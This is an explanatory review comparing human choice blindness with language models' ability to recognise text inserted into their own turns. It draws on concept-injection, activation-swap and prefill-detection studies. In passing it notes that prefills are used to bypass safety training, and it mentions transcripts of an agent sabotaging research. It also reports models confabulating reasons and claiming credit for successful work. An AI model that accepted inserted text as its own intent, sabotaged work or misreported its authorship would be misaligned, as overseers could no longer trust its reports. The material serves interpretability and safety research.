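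Remington, White and colleagues (2024), in *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people*, tested the role of politeness by comparing 16 autistic adults with 21 non-autistic adults. They expected the autistic adults to be less susceptible to social demands. Wu cites the study as evidence that social demands cannot explain choice blindness, but with only 37 participants, it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

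Trust in the experimenter may matter more than politeness. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues had 77 students choose between faces on a computer and explain each choice by clicking a button. One button was labelled "I chose the other card", so students could object without confronting an experimenter, but only 11% to 15% of each group detected the first swap.

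A fake error message then appeared on the screens of two of the three groups, and an actor came to fix the problem. One group saw him act competently, while the other saw him struggle and admit he lacked the skills. On the next swap, 44% of the students who had seen him struggle clicked the button, compared with 11% of those who had seen him act competently and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last swap, the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

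Marchant and colleagues suggest that people weigh an uncertain memory against a strong expectation that the experiment works properly. Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Let $m$ be the probability that a student remembers her choice correctly, and $s$ the probability she assigns in advance to the computer showing the wrong face. If she remembers choosing the other face, the probability of a swap is:

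$$P(\text{swap}) = \frac{s\,m}{s\,m + (1-s)(1-m)}$$

Suppose her memory is right 95% of the time, and she thinks the computer makes such an error once in 1,000 trials. The probability of a swap is then about 2%, so she should assume that her memory is wrong. If the incompetent experimenter leads her to expect an error once in 20 trials, the probability rises to 50%, even though her memory is no better than before.

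On this account, accepting the wrong face can be quite reasonable. The same goes for accepting a wrong answer in the surveys, since people sometimes misread a question or mark the wrong end of a scale. The account also blurs the definition of choice blindness, because the student has noticed a conflict between her memory and the screen and decided to believe the screen.

### Noticing without saying so

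Grassi and colleagues looked for *covert detection*, in which people notice a swap but say nothing. They ran two computer experiments, one with colour photographs and one with black-and-white faces, each with eight swaps in 30 trials. Participants looked at the supposed choice for five seconds before explaining it. Afterwards, the experimenters told them about the swaps, showed them all the pairs and asked which had been swapped.

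| | Colour photographs (41 people) | Faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Swaps identified afterwards | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| Swaps reported or identified | 92.1% | 71.7% |
| Unreported swaps identified afterwards | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Other trials wrongly identified as swaps | 3.3% | 8.7% |

Across the two experiments combined, Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not report. Most of these noticed swaps come from the colour photographs. With faces, participants identified less than a third of their unreported swaps, and some of those may have been guesses. But unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, so participants may have noticed swaps they could not identify later.

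Another weakness of the memory test is that participants already knew about the swaps when they took it. Someone who looked at a pair again might have worked out that she would never have chosen the picture she had given reasons for choosing. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning could have affected the answers.

Participants' comments from before they learned about the swaps are better evidence. When the experimenters asked the 41 people in the photograph experiment whether they had noticed anything special, 30 mentioned the changed pictures. Some had said during the experiment that this was the second time they had seen a picture they had not chosen, so they must have noticed the first one without reporting it. Ten participants never reported a swap when it happened, and nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

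Johansson and colleagues say that in the card experiment, by contrast, they would have recorded only one additional detection if they had stopped the interview after asking whether anything had seemed odd. Covert detection therefore explains the computer experiments better than the card experiment. Grassi and colleagues suspect that it also occurs with card tricks, where a person may doubt her memory because the alternative seems physically impossible.

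The experimenters also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Pupils widened more after swaps than after unaltered choices, whether or not the participant reported the swap. The experimenters could distinguish swaps from unaltered choices using pupil size alone, with 65.5% accuracy for the photographs and 60.8% for the faces. They could not use pupil size to tell which swaps a participant would report.

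Grassi and colleagues take this as further evidence that people had noticed. Pärnamets and colleagues found the same pupil widening in a 2023 study, but attributed it to extra mental effort without awareness of the swap. Pupil size cannot show which interpretation is right, just as a typist's slower keystrokes cannot show that she knows she made a mistake. The pictures may also have contributed to the widening, because the swapped-in picture is always one that the person rejected and may have looked at less.

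Rieznik and colleagues found a similar sign in their online survey. People were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they did not ask to change them. However, the computer had moved every altered answer close to the middle of the scale, and people may be less confident in mild opinions anyway.

Covert detection matters for the argument about self-knowledge because some participants who seemed to confabulate had in fact noticed the swap. Eight of the ten participants who never reported a swap told Grassi and colleagues that they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. They knew what they had chosen and were playing along. Others seem to have changed their minds when they saw the second picture again, and may have been giving honest reasons for a new preference. Neither explanation fits the people in the moral survey who argued against their own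 opinions and were then surprised to learn what they had originally answered.

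## Stored predictions in a language model as a counterpart to the efference copy

A person in a choice blindness experiment is handed a picture she did not choose and can check it only against her memory of the choice. A language model may be in a similar position when a user asks about a word in its own turn. If it has kept some trace of what it had predicted at that point, it could compare that trace with the word in the transcript.

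Language models have the components needed for such a comparison. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the activations at that token. At the last token before an answer, the activations in the later layers carry information about which word is likely to come next, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from them. Much of this information remains available after the word appears, because components called *attention heads* can copy information from the activations at earlier tokens to later ones.

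In the comparator model, the stored activations would be the predicted feedback, the word that appears would be the actual feedback, and an attention head could compare the two. The activations are less like the efference copy itself, because a motor system sends a definite command and keeps a copy, whereas a language model computes only probabilities and separate software picks the word. The stored activations can therefore contain a forecast of the word but no record that it was chosen.

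### The inserted-word experiment

The most direct test of this idea is the "bread" experiment in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The user asks Claude whether it meant to respond to a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" with the unrelated word "bread", and Claude usually says it did not.

To find out what this reply depends on, Lindsey used *concept injection*, which adds a pattern representing a known concept to a model's activations. For "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before Claude answered the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Lindsey then added the resulting pattern at the tokens of the sentence, in one layer at a time:

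$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{bread}} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{bread}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{bread}}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{\text{bread}}$ is the recorded activations, $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the average, $\mathbf{h}$ is the original activations at a token of the sentence, and $\alpha$ is the injection strength, which ranged from 1 to 16.

With the concept injected, Claude Opus 4.1 claimed it had meant to say "bread" and invented a reason why the word had come to mind. The reason was rather bizarre, and Claude then backed away from it. In another example, the invented reason was more plausible and Claude stated it confidently. People give similar explanations when their choices are swapped, but here the experimenter had altered the model's equivalent of a memory as well as the outcome.

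Lindsey repeated the experiment with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and measured how often Claude disowned the word. In some trials Lindsey injected nothing, in some the concept that matched the inserted word, and in some the concept for a random other word, to test whether any disturbance of the activations would have the same effect. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the replies.

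Injecting the matching concept made Opus 4.1 disown the word less often, but only within a certain range of layers. The effect was strongest just past the middle of the model. When Lindsey injected the concept after the inserted word, at the tokens of the user's question about it, the rate of disowning did not fall in the same way, so having "bread" active while answering the question was not enough to produce the effect.

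Of the Claude models Lindsey compared, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effects, though many others showed some effect. For each model, the comparison used the layer and strength that produced the largest drop in the rate of disowning. A rate based on 50 trials has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so choosing the best of many settings could produce a small drop by chance. Lindsey partly offset this by measuring the drop from whichever control condition had the lower rate of disowning. Even so, the results for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 are more convincing than the small effects in other models. Lindsey also warns that the results may depend on the wording of the prompt, since each experiment used only one or a few versions.

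### Reading a prediction or working it out again

A model could disown "bread" by recomputing what it would have said, or by reading the prediction it stored at the time. The experiment rules out recomputing from the visible words alone, because those words never changed. Lindsey concludes that Claude checks its earlier intentions.

This conclusion goes slightly further than the evidence. Lindsey injected the concept at the sentence rather than at the last token before the answer, where the model computes the answer's first word. The injection could have changed the word Claude was about to say, but it could also have changed how Claude represented the sentence. In that case, Claude could have returned to the altered representation after the user's question, worked out again what the sentence brought to mind, and arrived at "bread" without consulting any earlier plan. Lindsey acknowledges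 a spectrum between the two explanations, because a model can draw on anything from the raw text to a late representation of its intended word.

The controls do not fully resolve this. Lindsey checked whether Claude could still repeat the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it. But in a separate experiment, Claude could sometimes repeat a sentence word for word and also name an injected concept as the word it was thinking about. A model can therefore keep the exact wording while its other representations of the sentence change. Moving the injection to the user's question does not resolve this either, because a model that recomputed its answer would use the sentence, which this control left unaltered.

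A cleaner experiment would change only the activations at the last token before the answer, leaving those at the sentence unchanged. If Claude then accepted "bread", its verdict would depend on something stored at the token where it had prepared its reply. The reverse experiment would inject the concept at the sentence but restore the original activations at that last token. If Claude still accepted "bread", a stored prediction at that token could not be the reason.

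Lindsey gives two reasons why training might lead a model to read its stored predictions. Keeping track of whether earlier words were likely helps it predict later ones and helps an assistant notice prefills, which people often use to bypass its safety training. Both reasons are plausible, but recomputing the likelihood of earlier words would also help with both tasks.

### Swapping the stored question

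The closest work to a replication is by G. and Lindsey, who used a different method on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model made by Meta. They paired open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food", with specific ones, such as "Describe haggis". They told the model to answer the request and then report whether somebody had prefilled the start of its answer.

In one test, the model received the open request and an answer that already began "Haggis is", and it correctly reported a prefill. G. and Lindsey then replaced the stored activations at the user's words with those from the request to describe haggis, without changing the visible text. The model then reported that nobody had prefilled the answer. They repeated this in five domains where short prefills had reliably triggered detection. Before the swap, the probability of reporting a prefill ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. Afterwards it was below 0.01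 in four domains and 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

G. and Lindsey also produced the opposite error, in which the model falsely reports a prefill. The model answered the open request freely, perhaps by choosing pizza, and they swapped in the stored activations from the request about haggis. In all eight domains they tried, the model made this error for at least one timing of the swap.

This is strong evidence that the verdict depends on stored activations, and it extends the finding to a model outside the Claude family. But it does not show that those activations contain a plan, because the swap replaced everything the model had stored about the request. "Haggis is" fits the request "Describe haggis", so a model that only checked whether the words fit the stored request would give the same verdict without using a stored plan.

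The swap worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the answer, just before the model assessed whether the answer had been prefilled. The model apparently makes the comparison when asked, rather than relying on a judgement it made as the words appeared. In the comparator model, by contrast, the brain compares prediction and feedback during the movement.

Lindsey took part in both studies, and no independent group seems to have replicated the inserted-word result. Outside researchers cannot replicate it on Claude because they cannot inject concepts into its activations. They could run the experiment on open models, but later concept-injection studies have mostly repeated a different test from the same paper, in which the model has to notice that a concept was injected.

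### A running signal of surprise

G. and Lindsey also found something closer to the prediction error of the comparator model. They measured the surprise of each token, $S = -\ln p$, where $p is the probability the model had given it. The *entropy* of the model's prediction, $H = -\sum p \ln p$, is the average surprise to expect from the next token, and it is high when many tokens are plausible.

Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The entropy is about 1.04. The likeliest token has a surprise of 0.69, which is 33% less than expected, and either of the others has a surprise of 1.39, which is 33% more. G. and Lindsey added tokens of varying surprise to a text and measured the entropy $H'$ of the model's next prediction. The change followed a roughly linear rule:

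$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

A surprising token made the model less certain about what came next. This sensitivity, $a$, was similar in chats and ordinary web text, and in a version of the model without assistant training. The constant $\beta$ was strongly negative only in chats, where the assistant model became more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

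The signal also affects behaviour. When G. and Lindsey pushed the model's activations towards the pattern for high surprise, its next predictions became more uncertain. Pushing the activations towards low surprise made its predictions more certain. Prefills on an unplanned topic had a similar effect to high surprise. In all eight domains, the assistant model was less certain in the rest of its answer when "Haggis is" or its equivalent followed the open request than when it followed the specific one. The version without assistant training showed the opposite pattern.

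However, this signal does not seem to produce the explicit report of a prefill. G. and Lindsey divided the effect of swapping the stored request into a part along the patterns for surprise and entropy and a remainder. Adding only the surprise and entropy part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect. Typists show a similar split when their fingers slow after an error they deny making.

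### Concordance heads

Lindsey suggests that *concordance heads*, attention heads that respond when two pieces of information fit together, might carry out the comparison between an inserted word and an earlier intention. The idea of concordance heads comes from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

An attention head computes a list of numbers called a *query* at the current token and another called a *key* at each earlier token. It multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds up the results. The higher the total for an earlier token, the more the head draws on that token. The query works like a search term and the key like a label on a file.

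Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow, and traced how it arrived at "yes". At the word "yellow", the concordance heads attended strongly to "banana". When the question said "red" instead, a different group, the *discordance heads*, attended to "banana" and signalled that the statement was wrong. Changing the query inside these heads from yellow to red flipped the answer from "yes" to "no", even though the question still said "yellow". The same heads also seemed to help the model judge whether 18 + 5 = 23.

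Lindsey proposes that the query would represent the inserted word, "bread", and the key would represent the answer Claude had been about to give. Claude would accept the word if the two matched and disown it if they did not. Injecting the concept of bread into the earlier activations would make the key match the query.

Nobody has shown that this is what happens. Kamath and colleagues found the heads in an older and smaller model that was checking facts rather than authorship. Lindsey did not trace which heads Opus 4.1 used, or disable any heads to see whether the model stopped disowning words.

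The banana example also casts doubt on the idea that the heads read a stored prediction. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare that with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. The heads seemed to check directly whether the colour suited the fruit. Similar heads could therefore detect that "bread" does not suit a sentence about a painting, even if the model had never predicted a different word. Finding concordance heads in the inserted-word experiment would explain how Claude makes the comparison, but not what the key represents.

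### Noticing an injected concept

In the experiments where a model has to notice an injection, the experimenter tells it that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations and asks whether it detects one. The experimenter doesn't ask about authorship. These experiments can show whether models have access to their internal states, which a stored prediction requires, but a model could pass them without being able to recognise its own words.

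Three studies tested this ability in open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) injected 821 concepts into two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the parts of a smaller model that produce the report. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) stopped the injection before asking the model about it. The table compares their results with Lindsey's.

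| Study and model | Condition | Reported an injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | Best layer and strength; model also had to name the concept | About 20% | 0% |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | Range across layers | 3.6–53.9% | 0% |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | Range across layers | 4.3–31.7% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | Ordinary model | 10.8% | 0% |
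| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | After removing a pattern linked to refusing requests | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | After a text on how models could introspect | 39.9% | 0.8% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. For example, Lederman and Mahowald excluded incoherent replies from their rates, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured the probability of the word "yes" rather than counting replies. But every study found conditions in which models reported injections much more often than they raised false alarms.

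Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' design is the most relevant to stored predictions. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation and removed it before the model read the question, so any effect on the answer had to come through activations stored at earlier tokens. When the model had to choose the injected concept from a list of nine, its intermediate layers contained up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the right answer, although the model never identified "bread" or "cats".

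This supports the basic claim that a model can use its stored state to answer a question about itself, but the ability is fragile. The text that helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The injection also shifted answers to some unrelated questions that confused the model, by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with 39.1 for the question about the injection.

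Models often detect an injected concept but fail to identify it. In the experiments by Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of these errors were "apple". The models also needed fewer words to report an injection than to name the concept correctly. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people inventing reasons for their choices. Macar and colleagues likewise found that detecting and naming a concept depend on largely separate mechanisms.

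Injecting the concept of bread made Claude more willing to accept the inserted word "bread" than injecting a random concept did. A general sense that something is unusual cannot explain this result, because the random concept should then have worked about as well. Noticing an injection and judging an inserted word also seem to depend on different parts of the model. Claude noticed injections best when they were made about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1, in a layer where injection had no useful effect on whether it accepted an inserted word. Evidence that models can notice injections therefore only indirectly supports the claim that they compare words with stored intentions.

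Evidence against concordance heads calls for the same caution. Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that was critical for detecting an injection, and disabling whole layers of attention heads made little difference. The largest effect came from a component that processes each token separately. Replacing its output with the output it gave without an injection lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. But their injection continued while the model answered, so the model could detect the disturbance at the current token. Comparing "bread" with activations stored at an earlier token requires moving information between tokens, which is what attention heads do.

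### Are the reports just a bias towards "yes"?

An injection might make a model say "yes" more often without the model detecting anything. *Introspection or entropy* repeats the test on 14 open models and attributes the shifts in their answers to how confident each model was in "yes" or "no" before the injection. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) finds some evidence that models use their internal states, but describes the models' reports as narrow and sensitive to the prompt.

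Lederman and Mahowald found that this bias was only part of the explanation. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen3-235B said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and it answered "yes" 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. But at the better layers, it reported an injection in itself more often than it gave either of these answers.

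The inserted-word experiment is less open to this objection. The user asks whether the word was intended or an accident, so "yes" is not a natural answer. A general bias towards claiming the word should also have appeared with random concepts. A bias specific to the matching concept is still possible, because "bread" may seem a reasonable thing to have said when bread is strongly represented in the sentence.

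Another objection is that models may not distinguish a change in their activations from a change in the text. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues discuss work by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, who found that models able to report injections could not reliably distinguish injections from comparable changes to the input. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models detect anomalies in general. If so, Claude might treat a strange word and a strange internal state in much the same way in the inserted-word experiment.

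Other results suggest that the two are at least partly separate. Lederman and Mahowald replaced each model's acknowledgement of the instructions, "Ok", with an unexplained word such as "Bread". Without an injection, neither model ever claimed to detect an injected thought, even though its own turn contained an odd word. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether three smaller models could locate an injection among several words. When the experimenters swapped in a different word instead of injecting a concept, the models located it only 0.87% to 11.13% of the time.

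In both cases, the models might still have disowned the word if the experimenters had asked who wrote the text. They asked about injected thoughts instead, and a model can reasonably answer "no" to that question even if it would say that the word was an accident.

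## How language models judge authorship from style, preference and success

A language model with no usable record of having written a message has to judge authorship from other evidence, such as whether the wording resembles its own, whether it would have taken the same position, and whether the work turned out well. According to cue integration theory, people combine several kinds of evidence to judge authorship and give more weight to the more reliable kinds. Experiments that vary one kind of evidence at a time can test whether models do the same.

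Wang and colleagues, whose team includes researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, published the most detailed experiments of this kind in June 2026. In March, *Prefill awareness*, by Africa, Souly and colleagues, had described models' ability to detect prefills as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

### Answering "me" or "not me"

If a prefill contains a plan to seize power, a model may object to the plan without recognising that somebody inserted it. Wang and colleagues therefore used trivial questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They asked each model 1,527 questions, each in seven wordings, and kept only those it answered the same way every time. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

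They then inserted text that argued for or against the model's usual answer. The text went into the model's reasoning, the opening of its answer or a complete earlier turn. After the model replied, they told it in a new message that somebody might have tampered with its side of the conversation. The model had to answer immediately, with "me" if it had written everything and "not me" if it had not.

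Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the opposing insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned its own text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of opposing insertions in its reasoning and 66% of those at the start of its answer, and disowned at most 4% of its own text. Four of the eight models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) detected almost nothing.

Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on its own texts and its accuracy on texts with inserted reasoning, so two models can get the same score while making different errors. Suppose a test contains 100 texts of each kind. Opus 4.5 accepts all 100 of its own and rejects 35 of the others, so its balanced accuracy is (100% + 35%) / 2 = 67.5%. Another model might reject 80 of the inserted texts but also 45 of its own, which gives the same score, (55% + 80%) / 2 = 67.5%. Opus 4.5 is right every time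 it answers "not me", while the other model is wrong in 45 of the 125 cases where it gives that answer.

### Resisting a position without disowning it

Wang and colleagues also recorded resistance, meaning the model moved away from the inserted position in the rest of its reply. Detection and resistance often occurred separately. The table shows how Opus 4.5 responded to text that opposed its usual choice. Wang and colleagues report the figures for detection alone and resistance alone, and the other figures are approximations derived from the detection rates.

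| Response | Inserted in reasoning | Inserted at start of answer | Inserted as earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected and resisted | 23% | 7% | 5% |
| Detected but did not resist | 11% | 28% | 4% |
| Resisted but did not detect | 25% | 12% | 28% |
| Neither | 41% | 53% | 63% |

Across all models and conditions, balanced accuracy and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). A model that resists a prefill may still treat it as its own. In one conversation, an inserted turn, written as if by Opus 4.5, expressed a preference for an open-plan workspace. When the user asked for a final answer, the model chose a private nook and explained that its first answer, which was actually the inserted one, "leaned toward what sounds good socially".

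The separation was even clearer on 331 questions about ethics and about traits such as power-seeking. When the inserted reasoning opposed the model's usual answer, Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8% of the time, compared with 48.7% on the trivial questions. But its balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance. It tended to describe the inserted position as its own mistake or the question as leading.

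A model can resist an inserted choice without judging who wrote it. When the user asks it to choose again, a model that answers the question afresh will return to its usual choice whoever wrote the inserted turn. Its resistance can therefore come entirely from its preferences and the text in its context. Typists who slow down after an error they deny making may look similar, but their slowing depends on the keys they pressed.

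### Wording and position as separate cues

To separate the effects of style and preference, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted texts without changing their position or arguments. They then calculated how much foreign wording and an opposing position each changed the odds of detection and resistance. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. A ratio of 4.73 would raise a 10% chance of detection to about 34%, and a ratio of 1.74 would raise it to about 16%.

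| Model | Detection: foreign wording | Detection: opposing position | Resistance: foreign wording | Resistance: opposing position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.73 | 1.74 | 1.60 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.73 | 1.77 | 1.13 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.72 | 0.71 | 6.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.99 | 3.72 | 0.61 | 13.5 |

In the Claude models, style mainly affected detection and preference mainly affected resistance. Preference also affected resistance in the other four models. But style did not affect detection in Gemini 3 Flash, which was more likely to disown text when it disagreed with the position.

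Opus 4.5 also resisted more on questions that it usually answered more consistently, but its detection rate stayed about the same. When the inserted text was closer to the model's usual style, detection fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to 0% for openings and from 9% to 0% for earlier turns. Resistance also fell, but by less.

Some models accept wording that no person would mistake for their own. When Wang and colleagues rewrote the insertions as pirate speech, Opus 4.5 disowned 93.2% of them, but DeepSeek V3 disowned none of 2,076. Gemma 3 27B accepted 99% of texts written in capitals with rows of exclamation marks, but disowned 95.7% of texts in a cutesy internet dialect full of "uwu" and stuttering. These results are hard to compare with the others because a model may treat pirate speech as an invitation to role-play and not disown it for that reason.

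The results partly fit cue integration. If a model treats wording and position as independent evidence, their odds ratios should multiply. For Opus 4.5, that would give a combined ratio of about 8.2 (4.73 × 1.74). The measured ratio was about 7.3, and the difference could be due to chance. But any simple classifier might combine evidence this way. Cue integration also predicts that a model will rely less on a cue when it becomes less reliable, which Wang and colleagues did not test. One could test this by showing a model several genuine replies in widely varying styles and checking whether it then relied less on wording and more on position.

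When Wang and colleagues let Opus 4.5 reason before it answered, 77% of its explanations for answering "not me" to inserted openings mentioned wording. For inserted earlier turns, 69% mentioned wording and 50% mentioned a contradiction. For inserted reasoning, 97% mentioned an unusual structure, mainly a visible reasoning tag that the model rarely writes when answering casual questions. As with the reasons people give in choice blindness experiments, these explanations may not describe what caused the verdict.

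The model helped to create these contradictions. In one case, Opus 4.5 pointed out that the reasoning favoured saltwater while its answer chose freshwater. The two disagreed only because the model had resisted the inserted reasoning. Resistance can therefore help the model detect the insertion, if it later rereads what it wrote and infers that something was wrong.

### Foreign text or merely odd text?

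A model might disown text because the text does not match the model's own style or the rest of the conversation. Only the first reason requires any self-knowledge. Wang and colleagues replaced one turn in each of 198 existing conversations and asked 14 models how likely it was that the turn came from a different source. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. GPT-4o mini would do so only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

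Opus 4.6 seems to have noticed when a turn did not fit with the turns around it. It could not have succeeded by recognising its own work, because it had written none of these conversations. When the models were not asked about tampering and could just continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of their replies mentioned it.

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning of four open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) and asked the models whether anyone had changed it. The models did only modestly better than guessing, even when warned that changes were possible. In most tests, they did not reliably notice that the second half of their reasoning was missing.

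The models were also no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than changes to another model's. When Napa and colleagues told them that there was a change and asked where, the models located an irrelevant extra step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but almost never located a reworded or deleted one. This suggests that they detect text that is out of place rather than text they did not write. The result may not apply to the Claude models that respond strongly to style, because Napa and colleagues could not insert reasoning into closed models.

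More recent models also tend to attribute oddities in their text to themselves. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, August 2026) tested 19 open models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. As each model answered a simple factual question, software replaced every "the" with an unrelated word such as "rowboat". Surprise at the following words rose in all 19 models. The share of replies that remarked on an odd word varied from 1% to 46%, but fewer than 0.1% said that a word had been replaced.

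Qwen2.5-72B apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!" instead of "Rowboat". Gemma 3 27B said it had been trying to be playful. These explanations resemble those of typists who accepted the computer's errors as their own. But a model's surprise, unlike the typists' slowing, depends on the word in the text and would rise for an odd word no matter who wrote it. Cetoli also never asked the models who had written the word, and some might have given a better answer if asked.

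### How the question changes the answer

Wang and colleagues tried four versions of the authorship question on longer transcripts. Six models each worked on 50 real programming problems from the SWE-bench collection, then judged their own transcripts and those of other models. The *original* question asked whether the model had generated the messages or somebody had inserted them. A second version did not mention insertion, a third asked the model to reason first, and the *detailed* version explained how prefills work and listed signs to look for. The table gives the balanced accuracy of five of the models.

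| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0% | 54.3% | 71.0% | 41.0% | 56.9% |
| No mention of insertion | 53.7% | 52.7% | 77.3% | 42.2% | 55.0% |
| Reasoning first | 52.2% | 78.0% | 81.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% |
| Detailed | 76.7% | 86.3% | 67.0% | 58.2% | 46.2% |

No wording was best for every model. Asking for reasoning before the answer raised Opus 4.6's score by almost 24 points and lowered Opus 4.5's by almost 28. The ranking of the models also depended on the material. GPT-5.2 did worse than guessing on the programming tasks but scored 74.0% on ordinary chats with the original question. Opus 4.5 never scored above 55.2% on those chats.

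A more suggestive question could make a model readier to say "not me", but that cannot explain the results for the trivial preference questions. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on opposing text inserted in its reasoning rose from 72% to 96%. A score of 96% requires the model to be right about at least 92% of its own texts and at least 92% of the inserted ones. The transcript must therefore have contained enough evidence, which the model failed to use when it answered without reasoning. People in choice blindness experiments likewise detected more swaps when an interviewer helped them describe how they had chosen.

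Warning Opus 4.5 about prefills before the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But when the earlier turn was genuine, the model moved away from its own answer 12% of the time with the warning, compared with 1% without it.

### Credit for successful work

On the programming tasks, some models were more likely to claim successful transcripts as their own than failed ones. Wang and colleagues call this *success bias* and found it mainly in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suggest that these models partly confuse who wrote the code with who deserves credit or blame for it.

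A model that claims successful transcripts more often than failed ones may be inferring authorship correctly, although the pattern resembles self-serving bias in people. If a model solves 70% of the problems, the other authors solve 40%, and half of the transcripts are its own, then it wrote 64% of the successful transcripts and 33% of the failed ones. A model could use these rates to judge authorship more accurately by claiming successful transcripts more often. Successful transcripts may also differ from failed ones in length or style.

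In their study of people, Schreiner and colleagues avoided this problem by giving false feedback at random. A fair experiment on models would keep each transcript the same and randomly change only the final test result. Half of the transcripts would be the model's own, and the tests would pass equally often in both halves. If the model still claimed code as its own more often when the tests passed, success itself would be affecting its judgment.

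To compare models with people, researchers would have to give programmers the same task, using code they had written long enough ago to be unsure whether it was theirs. Some tasks should ask for code that fails a test, for example to reproduce a bug. Code that passed the test would then not do what the user wanted, which would help to separate a preference for good-looking results from goal matching. The experimenters should ask about authorship and credit in separate questions.

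Two findings mentioned by Wang and colleagues make a self-serving bias in models more plausible. Raj and colleagues found that models tend to attribute successes to internal causes and failures to external ones. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge an action more favourably when the transcript presents it as their own. Neither study tested whether success makes a model claim text it did not write.

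### Hidden formatting tags

Models can also use evidence unrelated to the content. Wang and colleagues reloaded transcripts with software that added tags to messages from GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence. The software's viewer did not show the tags to people reading the transcripts, but the tested models received them as text.

Wang and colleagues ran the test with and without the tags. They report that removing the tags lowered Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chat transcripts from 34% to 10%. On programming transcripts, the rate rose from 43% to 51%, but with only 47 transcripts in each condition, this difference could easily be due to chance. On a third set, the rate hardly changed.

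The model's use of the tags was in a sense reasonable, because a string of code that it would never write is good evidence that somebody else handled the message. But the tags were there by accident, and a high score based on them would not carry over to a conversation without them. Researchers who study how models recognise authorship therefore have to check the exact text the model receives, which may differ from what appears on their screens.

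### Harmful answers: "Did you mean it?" and "Did anyone tamper?"

Some of the clearest cases of models disowning text involve harmful content. When Wang and colleagues showed Opus 4.5 transcripts of an AI agent taking harmful actions such as sabotaging research, it answered "not me" 88% of the time. But they had no comparable transcripts that Opus 4.5 had produced, so the result does not show whether it recognised that the text was not its own or disowned the bad behaviour.

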